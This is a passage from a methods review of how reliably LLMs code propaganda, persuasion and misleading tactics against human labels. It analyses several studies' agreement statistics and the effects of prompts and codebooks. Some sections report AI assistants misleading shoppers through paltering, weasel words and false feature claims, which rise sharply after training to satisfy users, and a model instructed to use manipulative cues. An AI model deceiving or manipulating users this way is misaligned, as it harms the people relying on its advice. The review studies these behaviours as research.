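| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 44% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.97 | 0.44 | 60% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 0.95 | 0.56 | 49% | 0.81 | 0.56 | 48% |

On news, every model caught at least 90% of the propaganda but also marked 39% to 56% of the ordinary sentences. This combination of high recall and low precision inflates prevalence by an amount that is easy to calculate. Both measures have the number of correct marks as their numerator, so dividing one by the other cancels it:

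apparent prevalence / true prevalence = recall / precision

GPT-4o had a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.68 on news, so it marked about 1.4 times as many sentences as it should have. If 10% of the sentences were propaganda, instead of the test's 50%, it would mark five times as many as it should, and four out of five of the sentences it marked would not be propaganda.

The errors could also distort a comparison between the two kinds of text. If 10% of news sentences and 10% of posts were propaganda, GPT-4o would mark 50% of the news sentences and 25% of the posts as propaganda, and a researcher might conclude that news articles contained twice as much. Each specificity figure rests on only 100 ordinary sentences, but the gap between 0.55 and 0.80 is larger than chance would readily produce. In the balanced test of posts, GPT-4o and Qwen3 missed slightly more propaganda than they marked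 falsely, so high recall with low precision is not a fixed trait of a model.

Counting a sentence as propaganda if it is marked for any technique probably explains much of the over-marking. A model has 17 chances to make a false mark on each sentence. If the mistakes were independent, a false-positive rate of just 3.5% per technique would produce false marks on 45% of ordinary sentences. A prevalence figure for a single technique could therefore be much more accurate than a figure for "any propaganda", unless the model overuses that label. Loaded language (emotionally charged wording) was the most common label on false marks. The GPT models also overused name-calling and doubt, and on X they often labeled text as slogans, probably because of capital letters and punchy phrasing.

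Sharma and colleagues also gave each model the labels and reasons from a panel of three models, including its own, and had it label the sentence again. GPT-4o got worse, with its specificity falling from 0.55 to 0.43 on news and from 0.80 to 0.55 on posts, while the two weakest models improved somewhat. When GPT-4o instead received labels from two human annotators, its sensitivity was 0.83 and its specificity 0.86 on posts. That result is partly circular because the human labels used to score it came from those two annotators and a third person who consolidated their work.

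### Which techniques fail

In *Unmasking Propaganda*, Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026) asked models to list which of 14 techniques appeared anywhere in a news article. Six professional annotators and an expert reviewer had produced the reference labels. The best models had an F1 score of about 0.95 for loaded language and 0.82 for name-calling. No model scored above 0.21 for bandwagon appeals (join in because everyone else has), 0.32 for clichés that shut down discussion, or 0.47 for the black-and-white fallacy, which presents two options as the only ones.

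These scores are hard to interpret because F1 rises with how common a technique is. The articles averaged 875 tokens (words or parts of words), and loaded language was the most frequent technique. A coder that marked every article as containing loaded language would score 0.95 if 90% of articles contained it, while the same approach would score 0.10 for a technique found in 5% of articles. A high F1 for loaded language is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognize it, and part of the failure on bandwagon appeals may reflect their rarity.

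The models also erred in different directions. Dividing recall by precision shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash listed about 1.45 times as many techniques as the human labels contained, while Claude 3 Opus listed 0.65 times as many. Both figures pool all 14 techniques, so errors on individual techniques may be larger.

Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, had native speakers annotate 222 documents, which were parliamentary debates in Bulgarian and Polish and Telegram posts in Russian. The annotators had relevant experience and received training, and a curator for each language corrected their labels. The codebook covers 25 techniques in six groups. Five language models, most of them small, classified whether each sentence contained a technique from a given group, without being given worked examples.

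| Group | Examples | Range of F1 across models and languages |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Name-calling, casting doubt | 0.26–0.56 |
| Manipulative wording | Loaded language, intentional vagueness | 0.33–0.50 |
| Simplification | False dilemma, false equivalence | 0.14–0.39 |
| Justification | Appeals to authority, fear or values | 0.00–0.38 |
| Distraction | Straw man, whataboutism, red herring | 0.08–0.28 |
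| Call | Slogans, conversation killers | 0.10–0.27 |

Here too, much of the difference in scores reflects how common each technique was. In the Bulgarian debates, up to a third of sentences attacked someone's reputation, so marking every sentence as an attack could have scored as much as 0.50. The models scored 0.42 to 0.56. At most 8% of sentences contained a distraction, so marking every sentence as one would have scored 0.15 or less, and the models scored 0.08 to 0.28. Given these frequencies, the models were not clearly better at spotting attacks than distractions.

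Piskorski and colleagues report scores for individual techniques only for conventional classifiers, which learn from labelled examples instead of following a codebook. Intentional vagueness, the technique in this codebook closest to weasel words, had some of the lowest scores. A classifier trained on full sentences scored 0.08 in Bulgarian and 0 in Polish and Russian, compared with 0.42, 0.59 and 0.17 for loaded language. Each language's test set contained only 11 to 19 vague sentences. These scores are weak evidence of how a prompted model would do, but human annotators also found vagueness difficult, because they had to notice that clarity was missing. Straw men and red herrings were hard because spotting them requires remembering what the argument was about several sentences earlier.

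Agreement also varies widely in other work on propaganda. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) reports that two humans agreed closely on whether an article was propaganda, with a kappa of 0.81. The study also used trained classifiers for single techniques, which agreed with humans at 0.70 to 0.75 for loaded language but only 0.03 to 0.37 for doubt, which the study then dropped. Even human agreement is moderate when the task is to mark the exact words that express a technique. *ProBel* (2026) reports scores of 0.546 for Arabic and 0.535 for English between individual annotators and the final labels, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Marking exact words is harder than answering yes or no for a whole text, but researchers often judge models against those final labels.

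### When humans see only the model's marks

Munir, Kandala and colleagues (2026), in *Dharma, Data and Deception*, studied 100 YouTube videos that promoted or debunked cow urine as a health remedy. They transcribed the videos, translated them into English where necessary, and asked six models to insert a tag wherever one of 14 persuasive tactics occurred. Four people then accepted or rejected 2,471 of the tags.

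The annotators accepted about 97% of the tags for calls to action and for efficacy appeals (claims that the remedy works). Acceptance was lowest for rebuttals of opposing evidence, at 79%, and was about 80% for celebrity endorsements and group divisions. When Munir and colleagues applied a stricter consensus measure, acceptance fell to 65% for both rebuttals and appeals to moral obligation. Acceptance was higher for tactics with explicit wording than for those that depend on what a speaker is answering or implying.

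Acceptance measures precision. It cannot reveal missed cases, because nobody searched the transcripts for tactics the models had overlooked. Showing people the model's answer may also make them more likely to agree with it.

Two coders with the same precision can produce prevalence figures that differ by a factor of six. GPT-4o inserted an average of 3.3 tags per transcript and GPT-5 inserted 19.9, and annotators accepted about 90% of each model's tags. If the tags they checked were typical, GPT-5 found around 18 genuine instances per transcript and GPT-4o found three. GPT-4o therefore missed at least five of every six instances, unless GPT-5 was splitting single instances into several tags.

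The choice of model also affected the study's main finding, that promoters rely on efficacy, tradition and calls to action while debunkers rely on authority, rebuttal and scientific jargon. Each model's tags supported only half of this finding. GPT-5's tags showed a statistically significant difference for the promoters' tactics (p = 0.007) but not for the debunkers' (p = 0.211). GPT-4o's tags showed the reverse, with p = 0.385 for the promoters' tactics and p = 0.010 for the debunkers'.

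### How far an agreement score carries over

An agreement score also depends on which humans supplied the labels. Narayanan (2026) shows this in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, using 1,600 summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. An LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, rated the same summaries. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd workers'.

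Each crowd worker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so random clicking does not explain the low figure. The ratings varied with the article being summarised but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, and the dataset was built to compare systems. A weak judge does not explain the low figure either, since the experts' own ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did. Moving from the smallest model in the family to one 64 times larger raised agreement with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left agreement with the crowd near zero.

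Narayanan cannot say why the panels differed. The experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's scores before the second, so the procedure may matter as much as the expertise. The study also covers only one dataset, one model family and a task unrelated to rhetoric. It shows that a score may not hold for other raters of the same texts, but it does not test whether a score holds for other texts. Sharma and colleagues provide better evidence on that question, because GPT-4o's specificity differed by 25 points between news and posts under the same prompt.

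A model's ratings can match the average human rating more closely than an individual human's ratings do. Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*, asked 355 people to rate arguments for causal, empirical, emotional and moral appeals. Although the raters had a training session and a quiz, average agreement between pairs was low, with a kappa of 0.148 on a five-point scale and 0.321 when the scale was reduced to yes or no. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.514 with the average of a group of humans, while a single human's ratings correlated at 0.330 with the average of the others.

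This makes GPT-4o a better substitute for the group of raters than one hastily trained person, though that is an easy standard to meet. Averaging the ratings reduces random errors but doesn't correct a misconception the raters share. GPT-4o had also written most of the arguments, and its own emotional appeals may have been easier for it to recognise than a politician's.

Ji and colleagues then trained a smaller classifier on GPT-4o's scores and applied it to US presidential debates from 1960 to 2020. On 147 arguments from real debates, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.57 to 0.62. The classifier rated Republican candidates 0.021 points more emotional than Democrats on a scale from 0 to 1. The validation sample is probably too small to rule out that the classifier's errors differ between the parties by as much.

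### Whether human labels should count as the truth

Nakamura and colleagues argue that researchers should stop assuming the human is right when a human and a model disagree. Where a text has more than one defensible label, they would report a range of possible prevalence figures instead of choosing one label. *AI and Research Methods*, a survey of language models in political science, likewise argues that human-coded gold standards become less secure as models match or exceed people on some tasks. On this view, researchers should put more weight on whether the labels capture the intended concept.

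There is a case for human labels even if people are no more consistent than models. A research team that trains together makes many small decisions about what its concept means, and some never reach the codebook. The gap between 0.78 and 0.43 for the credit-claiming codebook suggests that such decisions can matter a great deal. The trained team's labels may well be closer to what the researchers had in mind, but nobody can reproduce them from the published codebook, and it is hard to count a model's label as an error when it breaks only an unwritten rule.

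Tai and Li propose settling disagreements between the model and human coders case by case. A reviewer reads the disputed text alongside the codebook and asks which label the written rule supports. If the rule clearly supports the human label, the model is wrong. If it supports the model's label, or if similar texts have received different human labels, the reference label is suspect. If the rule is vague or contradictory, the codebook needs revision. Some disputes can only be settled by adding a new criterion to the concept, and the researcher decides those.

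Three of the disputed sentences in *Council of LLMs* show that disagreements can stem from model error or from the codebook. A model marked an invitation to receive updates from a website called Freedom Outpost as loaded language because "freedom" has positive connotations. This is a clear model error, since the word is part of the site's name. Another sentence reports that a firearms expert questioned the lack of flashes from a gunman's window. The model marked it as an appeal to authority, but the codebook reserves that label for claims that rest on an authority's word alone, and the expert cites evidence. The model also marked the sentence as doubt, which the codebook defines as "questioning the credibility of someone or something". That definition covers almost any scepticism, so the codebook is at least partly at fault. The same definition supports the model's label of doubt for "What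 could possibly go wrong at Norwich?", which the human annotators had not marked as propaganda.

Because this procedure starts from disagreements, it misses mistakes that the human and the model share. They could easily make the same mistake with paltering when neither has the missing fact.

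## Agreement with human coders on misleading text written by AI models

Liang and colleagues tested AI assistants on 2,400 scenarios, many of which include an awkward fact. The assistant typically has to sell or recommend something. In one scenario, it has to sell a used car with engine misfires and a history of minor accidents, and the user asks what it can say about the car. OpenAI's o3-mini model then coded the answers for four tactics: paltering, weasel words, empty rhetoric (persuasive-sounding language without substance) and unverified claims (confident assertions without evidence).

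To check the coder, the researchers sampled 30 answers and recruited 1,200 people in the United States. Ten people judged each answer for each tactic after reading a definition and the conversation. The majority judgment became the reference label, and a tie counted as "present".

| Tactic | Agreement among participants (Krippendorff's alpha) | Agreement between coder and majority (Cohen's kappa) | Answers on which the coder matched the majority |
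|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 0.41 | 21 of 30 |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 0.39 | 21 of 30 |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 0.80 | 27 of 30 |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 0.21 | 25 of 30 |

The participants barely agreed with each other, but the coder agreed with their majority fairly well on three of the four tactics. This can happen because combining ten votes removes much of the randomness in individual judgements. With an alpha of 0.11, one person's votes on paltering would correlate at about 0.24 with the average of nine other people's votes, so the coder's 0.39 is probably better than a typical participant would manage. GPT-4o similarly did better than individual raters in the study by Ji and colleagues.

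But ten votes are not many when people agree this little. If another ten people judged the same answers, the two groups' average votes would correlate at about 0.55 for paltering and 0.24 for weasel words. Some of the coder's apparent mistakes may therefore be due only to which people happened to vote.

### The counts behind the scores

With only 30 answers, very few two-by-two tables produce both the published kappa and the published number of matches, so much of the original tables can be reconstructed. For weasel words, which Liang and colleagues describe as highly prevalent, only one pattern fits. The coder and the majority both found the tactic in 24 answers and both found it absent from one. They disagreed on the other five, four in one direction and one in the other. One side therefore found the tactic in 28 answers and the other in 25, but it is impossible to tell which from the published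 figures.

Liang and colleagues attribute the low kappa for weasel words to this high prevalence and point to the raw agreement of 83.3%. Kappa does fall when one label dominates, but a coder that marked every answer as containing weasel words would have matched the majority on at least 25 of the 30, and o3-mini matched it on 25. The majority found no weasel words in either two or five answers, and o3-mini left only one of those unmarked. The sample therefore provides almost no evidence of o3-mini's specificity, which matters most when a tactic is rare.

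All three disagreements on unverified claims must have gone the same way, so the coder's percentage differed from the majority's by 10 points despite a kappa of 0.80. The difference was 10 or 17 points for empty rhetoric and 3 or 10 for paltering. Paltering had a much lower kappa than unverified claims, but its percentage may have been more accurate because its nine disagreements partly cancelled out.

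These differences could have arisen by chance, without any bias in the coder. If each direction were equally likely, three disagreements would all go the same way a quarter of the time. But a sample of 30 is too small to rule out a bias of 10 points, and several effects in the study are about that size. For example, on the 2,400 scenarios, the rates of the four tactics rose by 7.9% to 9.9% after one model was trained to satisfy users.

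### Perfect agreement on the clearest answers

Liang and colleagues put most weight on the answers where at least 80% of participants gave the same judgement. The coder matched the majority on all of these answers, with a kappa of 1 for each of the four tactics. They conclude that the coder is reliable where people clearly agree.

They do not report how many answers met this threshold, but the alphas allow a rough estimate. If the participants had voted by tossing coins, about 11% of the ten-person groups would have split at least eight to two. With an alpha of 0.11 and votes divided fairly evenly overall, as they seem to have been for paltering, a standard statistical model predicts that about nine of the 30 answers would meet the threshold. A coder that made no mistakes on nine answers could still have a true error rate of up to 28% on similar answers, at the 95% confidence level.

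If nine answers met the threshold and the coder got them all right, its nine disagreements on paltering all fell among the remaining 21. It would then have matched the majority on only 12 of those 21, or 57%, which is little better than chance. A prevalence figure covers every answer, including those people disagree about, so the result for the clearest answers does not show that the figure is accurate.

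The evidence is even weaker for weasel words. Kappa is undefined if both sides label every text "present", so a kappa of 1 requires at least one answer that both sides considered free of weasel words. The full sample of 30 contained exactly one such answer. A coder has to mark texts that use the tactic and leave the others unmarked, and the claim of perfect agreement depends on a single example of the second task.

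### Agreement after reading the coder's reasoning

In a follow-up study, Liang and colleagues showed 300 people the coder's verdicts and reasoning for 30 scenarios, with ten people assessing each scenario, and asked whether they agreed. The majority agreed with the coder in every scenario and on every tactic, and individual agreement ranged from 89% for unverified claims to 96% for empty rhetoric.

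The researchers had good reason to show participants the coder's reasoning, because subtle tactics are easy to overlook and a reader who misses a vague qualifier may accept the coder's label once somebody points the qualifier out. But they acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably influenced participants, and the contrast with the main study suggests that the influence was large. In the main study, independent majorities rejected the coder's label for paltering on nine of 30 answers, while majorities who read its reasoning rejected none. Differences between the two samples of answers are very unlikely to explain the change.

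Some of this change may have come from people correcting their own oversights, and some from people deferring to a fluent explanation. Researchers could separate the two by giving some participants an equally well-argued case for the opposite label. If people accepted that as well, their agreement would be weak evidence that the coder was right. The study also tested its agreement rates against a benchmark of 80%, which comes from research on coders who label texts independently. That benchmark should be much easier to reach when people have already read an argument for one answer.

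### Facts that the participants did not see

The participants saw only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so they could not see information the assistant had but left out. For example, in the study's simulated online shop, a shopper wants the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust and allergens. The assistant's product list shows HEPA filters for the $302 and $363 models but does not specify the filter in the $268 model. The assistant recommends the $268 model as one that "may meet your requirement" and praises its value. It also calls the $302 model a great option, without mentioning that it definitely has the filter.

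Liang and colleagues present this reply as an example of paltering. The product list shows why, but someone who reads only the conversation cannot tell that the assistant had information about a better match. The study's design therefore partly explains the low agreement among participants on paltering.

The paper describes the coder's instructions but does not make clear whether o3-mini also received the assistant's private information. If it did, the kappa of 0.39 measures agreement between a coder that had this information and people who did not, and the people may have been wrong in many of the disagreements. If it did not, both the model and the people had to guess what the assistant had left out. Either way, the score does not measure how accurately the coder detects paltering.

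Unverified claims are easier to judge from the conversation because a reader can see whether the assistant supports its claims, which may explain the much higher kappa. But an unsupported claim can still be true. In another example from the shop, the assistant says that three microwave ovens all have a quick-start button. The product list confirms this for two of them and leaves it unspecified for the third. All three claims look the same to the shopper, so two coders without the list could agree perfectly and still be unable to tell the invented claim from the accurate ones.

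### Clear and borderline cases of manipulation

Researchers at Google DeepMind published a check that produced very different scores for largely the same coder. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), people discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, which tried to win them over to one side. An LLM coder searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the researchers had instructed Gemini to use such cues, and in 8.8% when they had given it only a persuasive goal and told it not to deceive.

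| Texts in the check | Source of the reference labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear examples with and without each cue | Two to five outside experts | Accuracy 0.948, precision 0.928, sensitivity 0.938 |
| "Challenge set" of responses that an earlier version of the coder had marked | Two lay raters | Accuracy 0.573, precision 0.699 |
| Small sample from the challenge set | Experts | Alpha 0.15 with the coder; experts' alpha with lay raters −0.046 |

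Much of the drop from 0.948 to 0.573 comes from how the researchers chose the texts. In the rare-tactic example, the hypothetical coder with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity coded 90% of the 1,000 texts correctly, but half of its 180 marks were false. If a researcher keeps only those 180 texts, the coder's accuracy falls to 50%, because the 810 texts it correctly left unmarked are no longer counted.

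The real challenge set was less extreme because an updated coder relabelled texts that its predecessor had marked, though the two versions probably still shared many mistakes. The selection also excluded every response in which the earlier version had missed the cue, so the check could not show whether the updated version still missed those cues. Even so, if the published scores pool all eight cues, they imply that the updated coder missed about a quarter or more of the cases that the lay raters identified.

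The other check overstated the coder's accuracy because the researchers built that set from clear positive and negative examples, leaving out the cases that are difficult to code. Neither 0.948 nor 0.573 is therefore the coder's accuracy on the conversations in the study. The precision of 0.699 is probably more useful for interpreting a prevalence figure, because that figure counts the responses the coder marked, and the challenge set was drawn from responses that a similar coder had marked.

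However, the lay labels may be poor. On the small sample that experts reviewed, the experts agreed with lay raters slightly less than chance would predict, while their agreement with the coder reached an alpha of 0.15. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the coder has learned a more stable, if conservative, version of the concepts. The comparison suggests that the coder is a better substitute for an expert than an untrained person is. But an alpha of 0.15 is about as low as the agreement among the participants judging empty rhetoric, and Akbulut and colleagues do not report how well the experts agreed with each other on these borderline texts. Without that figure, we cannot tell whether the coder performed badly or the task had no stable answer.

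Some of these cases are hard to settle in principle. For example, one policy under discussion was police use of live facial recognition. A model's statement that the technology has led to the arrest of innocent people is relevant evidence, but it may also be an appeal to fear. The codebook has to specify when such a warning becomes manipulative, and people may reasonably draw the line in different places.

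The study's main comparison is much more reliable than the individual percentages. For false marks to explain the whole gap between 30.3% and 8.8%, about 71% of the marks in the higher group would have to be false, even if every mark in the lower group were correct. By the lay raters' labels, about 30% of marks in the challenge set were false. The coder also marked only 1.9% of responses in simulated conversations where the researchers asked the model only to help someone reach a decision, so its false-positive rate on neutral text of that kind was at most 1.9%.

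### Errors that cancel overall but not for each tactic

A check with more texts can still hide large errors if researchers report only the average across tactics. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) had chatbots talk people out of conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. GPT-4o then coded each of the chatbots' sentences for seven persuasive strategies. This task is very similar to coding misleading tactics, although the strategies are not misleading tactics themselves, and the researchers published the errors for each strategy.

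Nine to 11 people labelled each of 300 sentences to check GPT-4o's coding. Overall, GPT-4o matched the human majority on 91.75% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.62. It wrongly marked a strategy in 4.21% of decisions and missed one in 4.04%, so it appeared to have almost no bias towards over- or under-marking. Its percentages for individual strategies were less accurate.

| Strategy | Marked by the coder | Marked by the human majority | Difference (points) | Kappa |
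|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, facts and evidence | 27.7% | 33.3% | −5.7 | 0.58 |
| Stories, metaphors or examples | 1.7% | 1.0% | +0.7 | 0.24 |
| Building rapport | 16.3% | 20.3% | −4.0 | 0.67 |
| Emphasizing unknowns | 22.0% | 12.3% | +9.7 | 0.57 |
| Highlighting harms | 6.7% | 7.0% | −0.3 | 0.45 |
| Socratic questioning | 8.7% | 7.0% | +1.7 | 0.79 |
| Credible sources | 12.0% | 17.3% | −5.3 | 0.63 |
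| None of these | 5.0% | 0.3% | +4.7 | 0.12 |
| Average | 12.5% | 12.3% | +0.2 | 0.62 |

The coder marked 66 sentences as "emphasizing unknowns", which means stressing uncertainty or the need to wait for more information, while the human majority marked 37. The coder made 33 false marks and missed only four cases, an imbalance far too large to be due to chance. This strategy was the second most common in the sample by the coder's labels but the fourth most common by the human labels.

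Overlap between two codebook categories may explain part of the disagreement. The category for logic and evidence includes pointing out that a theory lacks evidence, while the category for unknowns includes distinguishing unanswered questions from evidence of a plot. A statement that investigators have found no accomplices could reasonably go in either. Coders could choose both, but GPT-4o chose unknowns more often and evidence less often than people did.

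Kappa also poorly predicts the error in a percentage. The coder's percentage for rapport was 4.0 points too low despite a high kappa of 0.67. Its percentage for highlighting harms was almost exactly right despite a low kappa of 0.45, because its 10 false marks and 11 missed cases nearly cancelled out.

These errors could affect one of the study's findings. GPT-4o labeled the chatbot as emphasizing unknowns 7.2 points more often when discussing the attempt on Trump's life than when discussing older conspiracy theories. If GPT-4o's error rates were the same for both sets of conversations, the true difference was probably larger. But the instructions for the human coders described every sentence as coming from a conversation about the attempt on Trump's life, so the check does not provide error rates for the older theories. In the checked sample, GPT-4o wrongly marked 12.5% of sentences that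 did not emphasize unknowns. If it wrongly marked only about 4% of such sentences in conversations about the older theories, the difference in error rates alone could account for the whole 7.2 points.

The finding is plausible because so little was known about the gunman. Costello and colleagues also found a broadly similar overall pattern of strategies in the human labels for the 300 sentences. That similarity supports the finding about which strategy was most common, but it does not show whether the strategies changed between old and new conspiracy theories.

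### Whether a model has changed its answer

A chatbot can also mislead by defending a wrong answer when a user objects, or by seeming to concede while repeating it. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models questions about subjects such as health, law and history, then challenged each answer with a prepared line such as "That's completely false." Llama 3.3 70B coded the resulting 32,340 replies in several ways.

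One expert labelled 320 of the replies and a second independently labelled 100 of these.

| What the coder had to decide | Coder and first expert (kappa) | Two experts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Whether it kept authority, deferred to an outside expert or yielded to the user | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Whether it validated the user, stayed neutral or resisted | 0.72 | 0.69 |
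| What kind of support it offered | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Whether it explicitly apologised | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The scores for the claim itself are nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.54. Alnasser and colleagues infer that much of the difficulty comes from the fine distinctions between the categories and is not specific to the coder. In one of their examples, a model was challenged on the year the Berlin Wall fell and replied that the wall had not exactly fallen but had opened on 9 November 1989. Under the codebook, this counts as modifying the claim, although a reader could easily say that the model maintained it.

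Another result in the same study suggests that the experts shared an understanding of the categories that the coder does not seem to have picked up from the codebook. The two experts gave the same four-way label to 69 of the 100 replies, and the coder matched them on only 31 of those (44.9%). If ambiguity were the main cause of its errors, the coder should have done best where the experts agreed, as the models did in the study by Nakamura and colleagues. Instead, its agreement on those replies was much lower than its overall agreement of 70.9%. The 100 replies may also have been unusually difficult for the coder, since it matched the first expert on at most 62 of them but on at least about 75% of the other 220.

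Most of the disagreement between the coder and the experts disappeared when Alnasser and colleagues merged the categories for maintained and modified claims. When the only choice was whether the model had kept its claim, possibly in a softened form, or dropped it, the coder matched the experts' shared label 85.2% of the time. The study's headline figure, that models maintained their original claim in 65.0% of replies, is therefore less reliable than its finding that they maintained or modified the claim in 83.4%.

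The experiment also contains few examples of models defending wrong answers. Two other language models judged about 96% of the initial answers to factual questions to be correct, and a manual review of 50 answers was consistent with this. Factual questions make up about 27% of the scenarios, so if the 320 checked replies had the same mix, only three or four of them followed a wrong factual answer. The check tests how well the coder recognises in general whether a claim has changed, but it provides almost no evidence of how well the coder performs when a model is defending a mistake.

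### What the checks support for each kind of tactic

LLM coders agreed most closely with human coders on features that are visible in the wording. Explicit apologies had a kappa of 0.94, and Socratic questions had the highest kappa of the strategies in the study by Costello and colleagues. An LLM coder's percentage for such a feature can probably be used in place of a human count. However, these features seldom mislead by themselves. An apology can mislead when the model then repeats a wrong answer, but one model apologised for a supposed error about the year the Berlin Wall fell and then repeated its original answer, 1989, which was correct. To count the misleading cases, a coder must also identify what the model did with its claim, and someone must know whether the claim was correct.

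The main obstacle to coding weasel words and empty rhetoric is that people do not share a threshold for what counts. A language model may apply its own threshold consistently, which could make it useful for comparing similar sets of texts. But a finding that 80% of answers contain weasel words means little if ten readers of the same answer would split six to four. A more specific codebook and trained coders might fix the disagreement. The participants in the check by Liang and colleagues had only short definitions and about five minutes.

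The evidence on manipulative cues is stronger for large differences between groups than for any particular percentage. The evidence on unverified claims supports a count of confident assertions made without evidence, but not a count of invented facts.

None of these checks measured a coder's accuracy on paltering against the judgments of people who knew what the assistant had left out. The best evidence that the paltering labels are informative comes from another part of the work by Liang and colleagues, which compared the coder's labels in the simulated shop with a score for how well each purchase served the shopper. After the assistant had been trained to satisfy users, replies labelled as paltering were associated with purchases that scored 0.89 lower, holding the other three tactics constant. Replies labelled as containing weasel words showed no significant difference. Random labelling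 errors would weaken such an association, so the paltering labels must carry some information about harmful replies.

The shop also allowed a more direct measure. The researchers asked a coder what the assistant had said about the feature the shopper wanted, rather than whether it had paltered, and compared the answer with the product list. When the product lacked the feature, one assistant claimed otherwise in 11.8% of cases before the training and 67.9% afterwards. Labelling errors alone could explain that increase only if they were very common, for example if the coder mislabelled about 28% of the replies in each group, in opposite directions. However, this measure captures false or unfounded claims, which paltering avoids. The link between paltering and poor purchases doesn't show how common paltering is, because a coder that caught only half of the cases could find the same link.

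## What changes when the prompt, codebook or coding model changes

An agreement score applies only to the prompt, codebook and model that produced it. Changing any of these creates a new coder, which may give different percentages. Whether the difference is a problem depends on what the researcher changed.

| Change | Example for weasel words | Should the percentage move? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing the instruction | "Does the reply contain weasel words?" becomes "Are there weasel words in the reply?" | No |
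| Repeating the run | The same model, prompt and texts on another day | Only by a small random amount |
| Altering a definition | Vague qualifiers now count only if the assistant knew a precise figure | Usually, because the study now counts something else |
| Swapping the model | A newer model applies the same codebook | No, if both models apply it correctly and it settles every case |

A change of coding model is harder to interpret than a change of prompt or codebook. If two models using the same codebook label 12% and 20% of the same texts as misleading, the percentages alone don't show which model is more accurate, though the newer one may well be.

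Labels can also change while the percentage of texts labeled "present" hardly moves. If a reworded prompt turns 60 of 1,000 labels from "absent" to "present" and 50 from "present" to "absent", the percentage rises by only one point, although 11% of the labels have changed. Researchers therefore need to compare the labels text by text.

### Repeated runs and altered prompts

Nakamura and colleagues had seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) label the texts from their 14-study replication ten times, using a sampling setting that lets replies vary. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once for 11% of the texts on which all three students agreed and 41% of those on which they disagreed. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 1% and 2%.

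Even an unstable coder gives fairly stable percentages when it codes many texts. Suppose a fifth of 10,000 answers are toss-ups that the coder marks half the time. The number of marked answers would typically vary by about 22 from run to run, or 0.2 percentage points. Turning off the randomness would remove most of this variation, but each toss-up would still get an arbitrary label.

A change of prompt applies to every text and can push many labels in the same direction. Nakamura and colleagues made 64 versions of each prompt by including or omitting six components: a role for the model, the definition, the classification rules, a list of related expressions, a description of the study and an instruction to reason step by step. They measured instability with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of prompts under which a model marks the text. This is the probability that two prompts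 picked at random produce different labels. The table shows the average for four of the models in the seven studies with the highest human agreement.

| Model | Texts on which the students agreed | Texts on which they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.1% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.8% | 15.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.6% | 17.3% |

Six of the seven models were significantly less stable on texts that divided the students than on other texts. Mistral 7B was about equally unstable on both, so its instability seems to come from a general weakness in following instructions.

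Labels also changed on texts that the students did not dispute. The students disagreed on only 135 of the 700 texts in these studies, so about half of GPT-OSS-20B's label changes fell on texts they agreed on. A researcher who reviewed only the disputed texts would miss those changes, which matter most when a tactic is rare.

Including explicit classification rules raised agreement with the students by about 3.1 points, more than any other prompt component. The list of related expressions added 1.6 points and the role 1.3, while the other three added less than one point each. Removing the rules or the definition changes the codebook, so this experiment mixes the effects of changing definitions and changing presentation. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning would probably change fewer labels.

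### Clarifying a codebook

Nakamura and colleagues also tested a revision of a codebook for deciding whether advice to US leaders during Cold War crises mainly concerned an adversary's politics or military matters. With the original codebook, the three students' alpha with each other was about 0.27. After one of them wrote a more detailed version, all three recoded the same 100 texts and their alpha rose to 0.64. If the two categories remained about equally common, a pair of students would disagree on roughly 18% of texts, down from 36%.

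Most of the recent models also agreed more closely with the students, and several reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B got worse, perhaps because small models have trouble applying longer instructions.

Some of the students' improvement may have come from practice, since they had already coded these texts once. The models had no such practice, so their results are better evidence that the codebook helped. But a model's score could have risen even if its labels stayed the same, because the students' labels had become more consistent.

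It is also unclear which change helped. Nakamura and colleagues describe clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases. But the original and revised versions in their appendix have nearly identical definitions and rules, and the main difference is four worked examples, two political and two military. Either the appendix prints the wrong original or the examples produced most of the improvement. If the examples did, a researcher with a vague definition of paltering might gain more from adding a few coded replies than from rewriting the definition.

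A codebook revision that makes coders more consistent can also change the percentage of texts they code as misleading, and it should if the old wording led them to include the wrong texts. Researchers who revise the codebook partway through a study therefore have to recode the earlier texts before comparing them with the later ones.

### How often conclusions change

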